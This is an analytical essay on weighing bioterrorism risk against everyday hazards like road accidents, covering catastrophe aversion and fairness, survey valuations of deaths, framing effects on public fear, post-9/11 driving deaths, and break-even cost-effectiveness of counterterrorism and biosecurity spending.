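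Keeney (1980) showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that catastrophe aversion also conflicts with fairness. An example adapted from Rheinberger and Treich shows why. Two islanders face a deadly disease, and there isn't enough serum to protect both fully. Splitting the serum equally leaves each with a 10 percent chance of dying, while giving it all to one leaves that person with a 5 percent chance and the other with 15 percent.

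| | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split (10% and 10%) | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.2 |
| Unequal split (5% and 15%) | 80.75% | 18.5% | 0.75% | 0.2 |

The fair split makes it more likely that both die. The chance of two independent deaths is the product of the two risks, and for a fixed total, that product is largest when the risks are equal:

(p − d)(p + d) = p² − d²

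Let one death have a badness of 1 and two deaths a badness of D. The expected badness is 0.18 + 0.01D for the equal split and 0.185 + 0.0075D for the unequal split, so the equal split is better only if D is less than 2. Anyone who judges by the number of deaths and prefers the equal split must think two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one, whereas a catastrophe-averse person thinks they are more than twice as bad.

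There are two ways to address this conflict between fairness and avoiding catastrophe. The first is to value fairness separately from the death toll and decide how many extra joint deaths to accept for the sake of fairness. The second is to reduce the link between people's risks, which Keeney's proof leaves out because it assumes the risks are independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* extends the proof to linked risks, because independence rarely holds in real catastrophes. If the disease always kills both islanders or neither, and each has a 10 percent risk, the chance of losing both is 10 percent instead of 1 percent. Breaking that link, for example by keeping the islanders apart, makes losing both less likely without treating either of them unfairly.

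Causes A and B give every resident the same risk, so fearing B more is not unfair. That greater fear would conflict with fairness after an attack, when officials had to divide a limited supply of vaccine.

### What people choose, and what they would pay

Most people in surveys do not show catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of choices about other people's lives. Thirteen point towards accepting the more catastrophic option, three point towards aversion and three are mixed.

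In one of the 13 studies, researchers asked 222 people about accidents on the London Underground. Only 20 percent agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67 percent thought the separate accidents were worse. In the original serum experiment, which had 100 islanders, 52 of 53 people chose the equal doses.

An early test found the opposite. Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, asked whether it was better for one unidentified person in a group of 100 to die for certain or for all 100 to face a 1 in 100 risk of dying. Of 118 people, 100 chose the certain death, which rules out more than one death. When other researchers repeated the test, 42 of 53 people chose the shared risk.

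These answers are to hypothetical questions, most of which involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they reveal little about how people would weigh a million deaths. A majority view also can't settle an ethical question. But a government that gives extra weight to large death tolls can't easily claim that the public wants it to.

In 2009, the economist Kip Viscusi directly compared how people value preventing deaths from terrorism and deaths from traffic accidents. A nationally representative sample of 1,108 Americans read a reminder of how many people died on September 11, then chose between two policies with the same cost, one preventing terrorism deaths and the other preventing a different number of traffic deaths. Similar questions compared natural disasters with traffic. By varying the numbers, Viscusi could work out how many traffic deaths people treated as equal to one death from each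 other cause.

Vanderbilt Law School's *Study by W. Kip Viscusi Looks at Values Assigned to Fatalities* reports that people valued preventing a terrorism death about as highly as preventing a traffic death, and valued preventing either almost twice as highly as preventing a death in a natural disaster. People may value preventing disaster deaths less because they feel that some victims chose to live in dangerous places, or because they identify with the victims less.

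Neither terrorism nor natural disasters ranked above traffic, as both should have if people simply gave more weight to deaths that happen together. The survey measured trade-offs between deaths, not payments, and the reminder of September 11 may have focused people on an attack with about 3,000 victims. Questions about an epidemic might produce different answers.

Robinson and colleagues reviewed Viscusi's survey and 14 others for a project that US Customs and Border Protection partly funded. They started from a value of $6.5 million per statistical life in 2008 dollars, with a range of $5.1 million to $8.2 million, based on how much more employers pay for dangerous work. They then looked for evidence that people would pay more to avoid frightening or poorly understood risks. Several studies found no difference, and most found that people would pay more, but less than twice as much.

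A few surveys placed a far higher value on preventing deaths in catastrophes. A Japanese survey of 1,513 people implied that preventing a death in a nuclear disaster was worth 60 times as much as preventing one from routine fossil-fuel generation. Robinson and colleagues discounted this result because respondents appeared to pay little attention to how unlikely the disaster was, but Rheinberger and Treich count the survey as one of their three cases of catastrophe aversion. Robinson and colleagues concluded that the value of preventing a death from terrorism might be up to twice as high, or about $13 million, but called for more research. Only one of the 15 surveys, Viscusi's, asked about terrorism.

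Counting each bioterrorism death twice would not change the comparison much. Righetti's estimate implies about 330 American deaths a year, and doubling that gives 660, still a small fraction of the road toll. Uncertainty about the probability of an attack affects the answer far more than any extra weight these surveys support.

People may also value deaths unequally for reasons other than how many people die at once. Friedman (2014) surveyed 3,000 Americans, who compared 100 life-threatening risks in pairs on nine dimensions. Their priorities mainly reflected judgements about which victims deserve more protection and where government should step in, not mistakes about how large the risks were. Someone might reasonably hold that a state owes its citizens special protection against murder, but that would apply to a single stabbing as much as to an attack that killed a million people, and it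 would not apply to a natural pandemic.

### Deaths that will probably not happen

The opposite bias may be more common in practice. In *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*, Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2017) argue that people usually take more care to prevent predictable deaths than unpredictable ones, even when the expected number is the same. Planners can predict the number of road deaths fairly accurately, whereas a decision about a rare disaster will most likely affect nobody, with a small chance that many people will die as a result.

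Common statistical methods tend to underestimate low probabilities. People can also have rational incentives to act as if an improbable danger were less likely than it is.

Such an incentive could arise for a hypothetical company that owns $100 million and creates B's risk, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $10,000 a year, and a purely self-interested owner would spend no more than that on prevention. A company that killed 100 people every year would face claims every year, which would give it more reason to prevent the deaths.

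Deaths that are unpredictable for one decision-maker can be predictable for society. If 10,000 companies each had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that killed 100 people, almost every company would expect a safe year, but the country would still have about one such accident a year.

This account explains the neglect but does not justify it. Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt argue that there is no ethical reason to treat the two kinds of life differently. Summarising their conclusion, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where Cotton-Barratt worked, called the neglect a market failure that regulation or other policies may need to correct. Their argument supports as much effort against B as against A, but no more.

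Terrorism may be an exception to the pattern. Mueller and Stewart quote Michael Sheehan, a former senior counterterrorism official in New York City, who said that for officials "it's always safer to predict the worst". An official who warns of an attack that never comes faces no consequences, while one who played down the danger might. Bioterrorism could therefore get too much attention as a form of terrorism and too little as a rare epidemic.

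### Extinction and future generations

An attack that killed everyone would also prevent all later generations from existing. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 percent of people, and that this difference was greater than the difference between peace and the war that killed 99 percent. He reasoned that the survivors' descendants might continue to exist for a very long time.

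Suppose ten billion people would live in each century for the next million years, making 100 trillion future lives. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction each year would then mean an expected loss of 100,000 lives a year. If only people now alive count, the expected loss is about eight lives a year.

This calculation assumes that the absence of people who are never conceived counts as a loss, even though it is not a death. Some philosophers deny that it is a loss to anyone. The calculation also assumes that humanity is likely to last that long. If other causes gave humanity a 1 percent chance of ending in each century, the expected future would be about 100 centuries instead of 10,000, and the 100,000 lost lives would fall to about 1,000.

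The last premise is that expected value remains a good guide when probabilities are minute. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if a tiny chance of a vast enough gain or loss can outweigh any certain outcome. Under such a theory, a danger that is a million times less likely counts just as much if someone imagines that the future at stake is a million times larger, even without new evidence. A government that followed the theory might abandon road safety for a threat that nobody had good reason to expect. Critics take this as proof that something in the theory is wrong.

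A similar problem can arise without counting future people. Weitzman (2007), in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, argued that past experience cannot narrow the range of possible damage from climate change very far, so the least understood outcomes can strongly influence the analysis. He later argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis could not handle such risks at all.

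One way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as 1 in a million. But that would mean ignoring 20 separate dangers of 1 in 2 million each, which together amount to 1 in 100,000. Another way is to cap how bad any loss can be. Further deaths would then hardly matter near the cap, which is the reverse of catastrophe aversion.

Defenders of fanaticism, such as the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, argue that rejecting it also has drawbacks. Most people would give up the certainty of saving 100 lives for a 99 percent chance of saving 1,000. If they keep making similar trades, each multiplying the chance by 0.99 and the number of lives by ten, the chance falls to about 1 in 500 million after 2,000 trades. Anyone who refuses the final gamble has to say which trade was a mistake, though each looks much like the one before. Critics can answer that if a series of reasonable-looking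 steps leads to an absurd result, one of the steps must be wrong, even if nobody can identify it.

How much this matters for bioterrorism depends on the probability of extinction. If the chance is 2 percent by 2100, as in the informal Oxford survey, the expected toll in a country of 340 million people is about 74,000 deaths a year, twice the American road toll, without counting future generations. If the chance is one in a billion each year, the expected toll is about one death every three years, and the case for putting extinction ahead of road safety would rest almost entirely on people who have not been born.

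## How does framing change what people fear and support?

Most people judge bioterrorism by how it is described to them, not by calculating the risk themselves. Whether they hear about a worst case, a set of odds or a comparison with car crashes affects how much they worry and what they want the government to do.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the late 1970s psychologists began asking people to rate long lists of hazards on qualities such as how new or how controllable they seemed. Paul Slovic, who led much of this work, described it in *Perception of risk* (1987). Dread and unfamiliarity accounted for most of the variation in the ratings. People dread hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and forced on them, and they find hazards unfamiliar when the danger is new, delayed or hard to observe.

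In an early survey of 30 hazards, people rated nuclear power at or near the worst on every undesirable quality, but rated X-rays much better even though they also involve radiation. They gave the highest risk ratings to the hazards they dreaded and those they thought most likely to kill if something went wrong. People would probably rate an engineered epidemic as both dreaded and unfamiliar, unlike a car crash, which is neither.

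Surveys like this can't show whether dread makes people think a hazard is dangerous or the other way around. Experiments that change only the wording are better evidence.

### Paying more for less cover

Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, asked people to make hypothetical insurance purchases. According to Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* (2002), people offered more for flight insurance that covered losses from "terrorism" than for flight insurance that covered losses from all causes. The all-causes policy pays out whenever the terrorism policy does, so it cannot be worth less.

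Sunstein thinks the word "terrorism" brings up such vivid images that people stop considering how likely an attack is. The decision researcher Craig Fox (not the columnist Justin Fox) explains a similar result differently in *The Impact of Extreme Events in Decisions Under Uncertainty*. He argues that naming specific causes makes it easier to think of examples, so the event seems more likely. He cites another question from the same experiments, in which people offered more for hospital insurance covering "any disease or accident" than for insurance covering a stay "for any reason". Neither phrase is very frightening, so this result fits Craig Fox's explanation better. The difference matters because better figures might persuade someone who overestimates a probability, but probably not someone who ignores it.

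Insurance companies, which had real money at stake, have behaved much like the participants in these hypothetical experiments. *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2012) describes how American insurers covered terrorism in their standard commercial policies before September 2001 at almost no extra charge, even though the 1993 World Trade Center bombing had killed six people and caused $725 million of insured damage. After the September 11 attacks caused $40 billion of insured losses, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies or charged very high prices for it. Insurers in South Africa and Northern Ireland had also stopped covering terrorism after attacks in the 1970s.

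Kunreuther and Pauly suggest that insurers treat a danger as impossible until it crosses some threshold of concern, then demand a large premium because they can't estimate the risk. Part of the price rise after September 11 was reasonable, since insurers learned then that one attack could produce an enormous number of claims at once. But an insurer that had allowed for this beforehand would have needed a smaller rise.

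### Probability neglect

Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how likely it is. Sunstein's main evidence is a study by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people what they would pay to avoid taking part in a hypothetical experiment that carried some chance of a $20 penalty or of a short, painful but harmless electric shock.

| Chance of the bad outcome | Median payment to avoid the $20 penalty | Median payment to avoid the shock |
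|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

When the chance was 1 percent, people would pay seven times as much to avoid an electric shock as to avoid a $20 penalty, but when it was 99 percent they would pay little more than half as much. A fixed dislike of shocks can't explain both results. Strong emotion may not be the whole explanation, though. People can work out that a 1 percent chance of losing $20 is an average loss of 20 cents, but a shock has no obvious dollar value, and each person considered only one probability.

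In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) proposed that emotions influence decisions about risk directly, rather than only following from a calculation. Sunstein cites studies from their review in which people waited to receive a shock. The participants' bodily reactions depended on how strong they expected the shock to be, not on its probability.

Sunstein ran his own experiment with 83 University of Chicago law students, who stated the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Half the groups read a gruesome description of the cancer.

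| Cancer risk removed | Average payment, plain description | Average payment, gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 | $133 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 | $241 |

He predicted that the size of the risk would matter less to students who had read the gruesome description. A tenfold increase in risk raised payments by $123 (173 percent) with the plain description and by $108 (81 percent) with the gruesome one, but the difference between the percentage increases was not statistically significant. The experiment is weak evidence that emotion makes people ignore probability.

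It is much better evidence that people are insensitive to small probabilities in general. Averaged over both descriptions, the students offered $104 to remove the smaller risk and $221 to remove one ten times as large, which is $104 million per expected cancer for the smaller risk and $22 million for the larger. Sunstein cites a study by Kunreuther and co-authors in which people offered about the same for insurance whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. If readers respond the same way to forecasts of an engineered epidemic, estimates that differ 200-fold, like those from Parry and colleagues' forecasters, will worry them about equally.

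Insensitivity to small probabilities can also make people too relaxed. In another study Sunstein cites, researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million, and 90 percent said they would not wear a seat belt. But someone who makes two trips a day for 55 years takes about 40,000 trips, for a total risk of about 1 percent.

Describing the worst case may be useful for dangers that people neglect. Sunstein argues in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that people are more likely to protect themselves when their attention is focused on the bad outcome. In his 2002 essay, he advises officials who want to raise concern about a genuine danger to describe the worst case and leave out the statistics. Officials who follow this advice have to be right about which dangers are genuine, because the method is equally effective at raising concern about dangers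 that are not.

### Driving instead of flying

Fear after September 11 also seems to have caused deaths on the road. Airline passenger miles were 20 percent lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, 17 percent lower in November and 12 percent lower in December. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thought that many people who avoided flying had driven instead, and that some had died as a result. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), he tested this with government data on driving and fatal crashes.

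From January to August 2001, Americans drove 0.9 percent more than in the same months of 2000. After the September 11 attacks, the increase was 2.8 percent from October to December and stayed near 3 percent until the following September, then fell to 0.5 percent. In the first three months after the attacks, driving rose most on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance traffic. The increase there was 5.2 percent.

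Gigerenzer then compared fatal crashes with the average for 1996 to 2000, adjusted for a slight rise that had begun before the attacks:

317 extra crashes (October to December 2001) + 1,188 (January to September 2002) = 1,505

1,505 crashes × 1.06 deaths per crash ≈ 1,595 deaths

That is about six times the 256 people who died on the four hijacked planes. The excess averaged 125 crashes a month, while in the previous five years the largest deviation from the baseline for a given month averaged about 115. A single month with that excess would not mean much, but all twelve months were above the baseline. Gigerenzer notes that a study of this kind cannot rule out every other explanation.

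Estimates of the extra road deaths in the first three months vary widely. Gigerenzer's earlier paper, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), gave a figure of 353 for October to December 2001. Other researchers, who used the trend in road deaths up to August as their baseline, arrived at 1,018 for the same months. A critique subtitled *An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?* questioned the reasoning. The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from group totals. National figures show that flying fell and driving rose, but not that the people who stopped flying drove instead.

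Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, describe a more damaging objection from Su, Tran and colleagues (2009). American driving grew by an average of 2.91 percent a year between 1970 and 2004, so a rise of 2.9 percent in late 2001 was normal. Su and colleagues found no significant national increase in driving or road deaths, but deaths did rise in the Northeast, where police also issued more citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs. Su and colleagues concluded that stress had made people near the attacks drive worse.

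Gigerenzer and a colleague replied in 2012 with figures for each state. Monthly driving rose by 27.2 miles per inhabitant, compared with the usual 9.9. It rose most in states with more highway or more cars per person, and deaths rose where driving did, whether or not the state was close to New York. They pointed out that the test by Su and colleagues used only nine monthly totals, too few to detect a moderate change. The state figures make it likely that people drove more and that some died as a result, but the number of deaths could easily be several hundred higher or lower than 1,595. Fear may not have caused all of the extra driving, since new security checks also made flying slower and less convenient.

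Attacks elsewhere had different effects. After bombs on trains in Madrid killed 191 people in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they did not drive more and road deaths did not rise. In July 2005, four bombs on London's public transport killed 52 people. Ayton and colleagues found that, through the following March, Underground journeys were 7.1 percent below the expected number and bicycle journeys were 10.6 percent above it. In the second half of 2005, 1,604 cyclists were killed or injured, 214 more than predicted. Nearly all of the 214 were probably injuries, because about 16 cyclists a year died in London at the time. Car casualties did not increase. Central London has few parking spaces and charges drivers to enter, so many frightened commuters could not easily switch to cars.

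Driving from Boston to Los Angeles would have been safer than flying only if flying had become roughly 250 times as dangerous. Gigerenzer cites an estimate that a nonstop flight between the two cities is about as likely to kill a passenger as 12 miles of driving, and the drive is about 3,000 miles.

### Do accident comparisons correct the error?

Gigerenzer wants governments to publicise such comparisons. He does not expect facts to change everyone's behaviour, but he thinks they can help people understand and control their first reactions, although his paper did not test this.

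Risk communication specialist Peter Sandman and his colleagues tested the effect of outrage in experiments that Sunstein describes. People read about a risk from nuclear waste, which tends to cause outrage, or from radon, a natural radioactive gas that tends not to. When the two risks were identical, people felt more threatened by the nuclear waste and were more willing to act against it. Outrage had nearly as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. When the researchers added comparisons with normal levels of risk, outrage still had almost the same effect as a 2,000-fold increase in risk.

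The comparisons therefore helped, but most of the effect of outrage remained. They worked best when a trusted, neutral source also gave readers a chart ranking different risks and an official level at which action was needed. Explanations from a distrusted source, such as whoever had caused the problem, might not help much. A slogan about bathtubs offers far less information, and it often comes from someone arguing against security spending.

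Craig Fox suspects that accident comparisons could backfire. In an experiment he ran with a colleague, people were more willing to bet on their prediction for a Russian election after a reminder of an election in the Dominican Republic, which they knew less about, than after a reminder of an American one. Thinking about something familiar seems to make people more aware of how little they know about something else, so a reminder of car accidents might make a hijacking more daunting. Fox also tells of a friend who refused to fly to a conference after September 11, saying, "I know the probability of disaster is very low." The friend was bothered by not knowing what that probability was.

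Studies that Sunstein cites found that discussing a very small risk made people more concerned about it, even when most of the discussion was trustworthy reassurance. In another study he cites, by Kip Viscusi, people who received one high and one low estimate of a risk gave more weight to the high one, whether it came from industry or government. Sunstein therefore suggests that officials who want to calm the public may do better to change the subject or talk about the value of the activity people fear. President Bush took the second approach after the attacks, when he encouraged Americans to fly as a patriotic act.

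### One estimate, four descriptions

Righetti's estimate of the danger from lone attackers, with its average corrected, can produce four very different sentences.

| Framing | What a reader might hear | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case only | One person could start an epidemic that kills 100 million people. | How likely it is |
| Yearly odds | There is a 1 in 700 chance each year that lone attackers start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. | Whether it would kill 20,000 people or 20 million |
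| Expected deaths | Lone attackers with engineered viruses will kill an average of 8,000 people a year worldwide. | That almost every year would have no deaths, and a few could have millions |
| Comparison with road deaths | An American is about 110 times as likely to die on the road. | That the road toll is close to a count while the other figure depends partly on guesswork, and that the epidemic's deaths would come together and be deliberate |

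Someone who wanted to cause alarm would choose the first sentence, and someone who wanted to cut biodefence spending would choose the last. The same estimate can be stated as about a 1 in a million chance that any given American will die this way in a year, or as about a 1 in 14 chance that the world will have such an epidemic over 50 years. The expected-deaths sentence is the easiest to misread, because it sounds as if these deaths are already happening.

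A more complete description would include the chance of such an epidemic, about 1 in 700 each year, the probable death toll of between 100,000 and 10 million people, and the wide disagreement among specialists about the odds. This would fit in most news stories about bioterrorism, but it would not work well as a headline.

### Is public fear a mistake?

Slovic argues that the public and the experts are each rational in their own way and should respect each other's insights. Experts mostly count deaths, while the public also considers whether victims accepted the risk, whether they could control it and who bears it. On this view, someone who fears terrorists more than bathtubs may know that bathtubs kill more people but object more to deliberate killing.

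Sunstein accepts that people care about such things, but thinks neglect of probability explains much of the disagreement over terrorism, shark attacks and nuclear power. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), he adds that terrorists understand this weakness and use it to cause fear far out of proportion to the likely harm.

The experiments give each side some support. A strong objection to being shocked could explain why people would pay more to avoid a shock than a fine, but not why they would pay almost as much to avoid a 1 percent chance of a shock as a 99 percent chance. Concern about justice also doesn't explain why Sandman's readers reacted the same way to nuclear waste whether its risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. But they also feared nuclear waste more than radon at equal risk, which is easier to defend because companies and governments create nuclear waste, while radon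 seeps out of the ground.

Friedman's finding that people's priorities mainly reflect moral judgements also supports Slovic. Viscusi's survey is evidence against Slovic, since respondents valued preventing terrorism deaths no more than preventing traffic deaths. Loss of control is also a weaker explanation than it first seems, because, as Gigerenzer observes, car passengers have little control over the driving but typically feel little fear.

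Uncertainty gives people another reason to fear terrorism more than an average suggests. *Sacrificing Civil Liberties to Reduce Terrorism Risks* argues that there is little hard evidence about the risk and that the uncertainty is lopsided because catastrophes are possible but very unlikely. Craig Fox's friend therefore had a point, but it applies more to engineered epidemics than to air travel, which has decades of records.

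These disagreements help explain why accident comparisons have had so little effect on counterterrorism policy. Mueller and Stewart published versions of their argument in 2010, 2014 and 2018, and in the later ones they still objected to the same kind of spending. Anger about a murder doesn't come from miscalculating risk, so correcting the numbers won't change an angry person's mind. Comparing the victims with people who drowned in the bath can also sound callous, especially soon after an attack. An elected official who makes the comparison is likely to lose support and gain little, even if it is accurate.

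Officials might also have good reason to respond to fear they think is exaggerated. Sunstein points out that fear is unpleasant and can lead to harmful behaviour. If reassurance fails, he thinks regulation is justified as long as the reduction in fear is worth the cost. Visible airport security in late 2001 might have saved some lives on the road by persuading people to fly again, even if it never stopped a hijacker. But the queues could have led other travellers to drive.

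## How should the comparison guide spending?

The next dollar does most good where it prevents the most deaths, which may not be where the most people die.

Suppose a government has $250 million a year for one of two programmes. The first rebuilds dangerous stretches of road and saves 50 lives a year, at $5 million per life. The second improves biosecurity and makes an epidemic that would kill 2.5 million people 10% less likely in any given year. The number of lives it saves depends on how likely that epidemic was to begin with.

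| Yearly chance of the epidemic | Expected lives saved a year | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 750 | $333,000 |
| 0.02% | 50 | $5 million |
| 0.003% | 7.5 | $33 million |

At 0.3 percent a year, the biosecurity programme saves 15 times as many lives as the road programme, but at 0.003 percent the road programme saves almost seven times as many. A large death toll, such as that from road accidents, suggests only that cheap ways to save lives may remain.

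The cost of saving one more life, or marginal cost per life, varies enormously even among ordinary hazards. Mueller and Stewart list American safety rules whose cost per life saved ranges from $140,000, for seat belts and air bags, to $155 billion, for limits on two weedkillers in drinking water. The cost also tends to rise as spending grows, because governments usually adopt the cheap and effective measures first. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, cite a study of security in shopping centres. Reporting suspicious packages was among the cheapest measures and cut the risk by 60 percent, while searching bags at the entrances cut it by 15 percent and was costly and inconvenient.

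### The break-even probability

The two programmes tie when the yearly chance of the epidemic is 0.02 percent, or 1 in 5,000. This is the biosecurity programme's break-even probability, the yearly chance of an event at which a measure against it is just worth its cost:

p = C / (r × N × V)

C is the yearly cost, r is the share of the risk that the measure removes, N is the number of deaths, and V is the value of saving one life. Here V is $5 million, because the road programme can save lives at that price:

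p = $250 million / (0.1 × 2.5 million × $5 million) = 0.0002

If no such road programme were available, the government could use its own value of a statistical life, $14.2 million. The break-even probability would then fall to 0.007 percent, or about 1 in 14,000.

The method is useful because people can agree on a decision without agreeing on a probability. Someone who puts the chance of the epidemic at 0.1 percent a year and someone who puts it at 1 percent should both choose biosecurity. Mueller and Stewart apply the same reasoning to the Los Angeles police, who had an annual budget of $1.3 billion. If a life is valued at $7 million, the police would have to save about 185 lives a year to justify that budget. The city had about 300 homicides a year and about as many road deaths, so it is easy to believe that without a police force the total would rise by at least 185.

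An official may be unsure which probability is right. Suppose the only candidates are 0.3 percent and 0.003 percent. If the official averages them, weighting each by the chance that it is right, the result favours spending on biosecurity when the higher figure has more than about a 6 percent chance of being right. That is a low threshold, and people who want money for a programme have a strong incentive to argue that a frightening estimate meets it. The official should therefore ask what evidence supports even 6 percent confidence in the higher figure.

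The result also depends on whether the government counts deaths abroad. Most forecasts of engineered epidemics cover the whole world. If an American government counted only Americans, and they died in proportion to their 4 percent share of the world's population, the epidemic would kill 100,000 of them. At 0.3 percent a year, the programme would save 30 American lives at $8.3 million each, and the road programme would cost less per life saved. The break-even probability would rise to 0.5 percent.

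The share of risk the programme removes matters just as much. If it cut the risk by a twentieth instead of a tenth, the break-even probability would double. Nobody has observed that share for an engineered epidemic.

### Counterterrorism and the 11,797 lives

In 2018 Mueller and Stewart wrote that, even if each life is assigned a high value, American counterterrorism spending would have had to save 11,797 lives a year to begin to be justified. They did not believe it had saved anywhere near that many.

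This figure almost certainly includes the cost of wars. A colleague of Mueller's, in a post for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, used an estimate of $2.8 trillion for all federal counterterrorism spending since the September 11 attacks. More than 60 percent of it was emergency defence spending and overseas military operations. Dividing by $15 million a life gives 188,740 lives over 16 years, or 11,796 a year, one fewer than Mueller and Stewart's figure. Counting only spending on security at home gives much lower figures.

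| Spending counted | Yearly cost | Value of a life | Lives needed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All federal counterterrorism, with wars, 2002–2017 | $177 billion | $15 million | 11,796 |
| Federal homeland security alone, 2002–2017 | $61 billion | $15 million | 4,077 |
| Domestic counterterrorism, 2014 estimate | $100 billion | $14 million | 6,000 to 7,000 |
| Increase in domestic spending after 2001 | $75 billion | $15 million | 5,000 |

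The Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2022) gives a later estimate of 4,800 lives a year. Using 11,797 as the threshold for airport screening or biodefence therefore sets it two to three times too high. Even the lowest estimate is more than 500 times the eight people a year whom terrorists killed in the United States from 2002 to 2016.

These figures count only deaths, and 11,797 lives would equal about four attacks like September 11 every year. Mueller and Stewart also say that the spending would have had to stop more than one such attack every other year. That test is much easier to pass because it also counts damaged property, lost business and lost tourism.

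Their more careful calculations use this broader measure. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, took the $75 billion a year that governments had added to domestic security since 2001. They assumed that older measures and a more watchful public had already removed 50 percent of the risk, and that the new money removed another 45 percent. For attacks that each did $100 million of damage, the number needed to justify the money was

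$75 billion / ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667 attacks a year

In 2014 they changed the two shares to 45 and 50 percent, which gave these results:

| Type of attack | Assumed loss | Attacks a year needed to justify $75 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 |
| September 11, 2001 | $200 billion | 0.75 |
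| Nuclear explosion in Manhattan | $5 trillion | 0.03 |

These are attacks that would have happened without any security measures. The last row amounts to one nuclear explosion every 33 years. Mueller and Stewart (2011), an earlier version of the paper in *Terror, Security, and Money*, contrasts a similar result with Vice President Dick Cheney's remark that if there was a one percent chance that al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapon, the government had to pursue it as if it were true. By their calculation, the added spending would pay off only if the yearly chance of al-Qaeda actually setting one off in a crowded city was at least 3.3 percent.

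The two shares of risk are assumptions, though Mueller and Stewart meant them to favour the spending. Some critics object that preventing a murder is worth more than preventing an accident. Law & Liberty's *Do We Spend Too Much on Preventing Terrorism?* questions whether the two kinds of death are equivalent, and Conversable Economist's *Putting Terrorism Risks in Context* (2014) accepts that it can make sense to pay more to prevent a terrorism death, but not to write a "blank check". A value of $15 million per death prevented is already about twice the ordinary figure that Mueller and Stewart use, so the objection holds only if preventing a terrorism death is worth several times more than that.

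Two former Obama administration officials, Jennie Easterly and Joshua Geltzer, argued that the public expects protection from terrorists but has never asked for protection from bathtubs. Mueller and Stewart reply that the United States added well over $1 trillion to homeland security spending after 2001, yet many Americans still told pollsters they felt no safer from terrorism, which suggests the spending did little to reassure them.

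Another objection is that preventing a large attack might also prevent a war. Mueller and Stewart agree that this could justify the spending in theory, but after September 11 the United States paid for both the security and the wars.

These totals all cover the whole budget, but officials usually decide about parts of it, so the method works better on single programmes. The FBI spent about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. If that removed 90 percent of the risk, it would pay for itself by stopping one attack like September 11 every 60 years, which Mueller and Stewart concede some people would find plausible. Armed air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much and, in their view, reduced the risk negligibly, while stronger cockpit doors appeared to be worth the money.

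What else the money could buy also matters. Mueller and Stewart cite a panel of experts who calculated that $2 billion spent on vaccinating children and improving nutrition could save more than 1.5 million lives, or about $1,300 a life. Most of those lives would be outside the United States, so the best use of the money again depends on whose deaths the government counts.

### What is it worth to prevent the very worst attack?

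Millett and Snyder-Beattie applied cost-effectiveness analysis to the whole range of biological threats. They sorted the threats into incidents, events, disasters, crises, global catastrophes and existential risks. A global catastrophe kills about 100 million people, and an existential risk could kill everyone.

They based the frequencies of the smaller classes on history. They expected one incident a year, with at most tens of deaths. For larger attacks they used biological warfare by states, because there were no examples by terrorists. They found 18 known or possible cases between 1915 and 2000, about one every five years. Most took place before the treaty that banned biological weapons, and many during rare wars between great powers, so they halved the rate to 10 percent a year. They put the chance of a disaster, which kills thousands or tens of thousands, at 1 percent a year.

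Human extinction has no past cases to count, so they made three separate estimates of its probability. One comes from the informal Oxford survey, which gave a 2 percent chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 and a 0.05 percent chance from a natural one. Another starts from a published estimate of the chance that an accident in American research on dangerous pathogens would cause a pandemic. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries, which gave a 0.016 to 0.8 percent chance of a pandemic each year. Then they assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in extinction or permanent collapse, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

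The remaining estimate comes from their power law for attacks, under which one attack in 71,000 kills more than five billion people. Assuming one attack a year and a 10 percent chance that a death toll that large would lead to extinction, the extinction risk is about 1.4 in a million a year. A similar calculation for war gave 0.5 in a million.

To estimate costs, they considered a programme to bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. They put the price at $250 billion for a century. Following the World Bank, which expected such standards to prevent at least 20 percent of pandemics, they assumed that the programme would cut deaths from biological attacks by 20 percent. They assumed that it would cut the risk of extinction by only 1 percent, because anyone who built such a disease would probably design it to defeat medical defences. The formula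 is

cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

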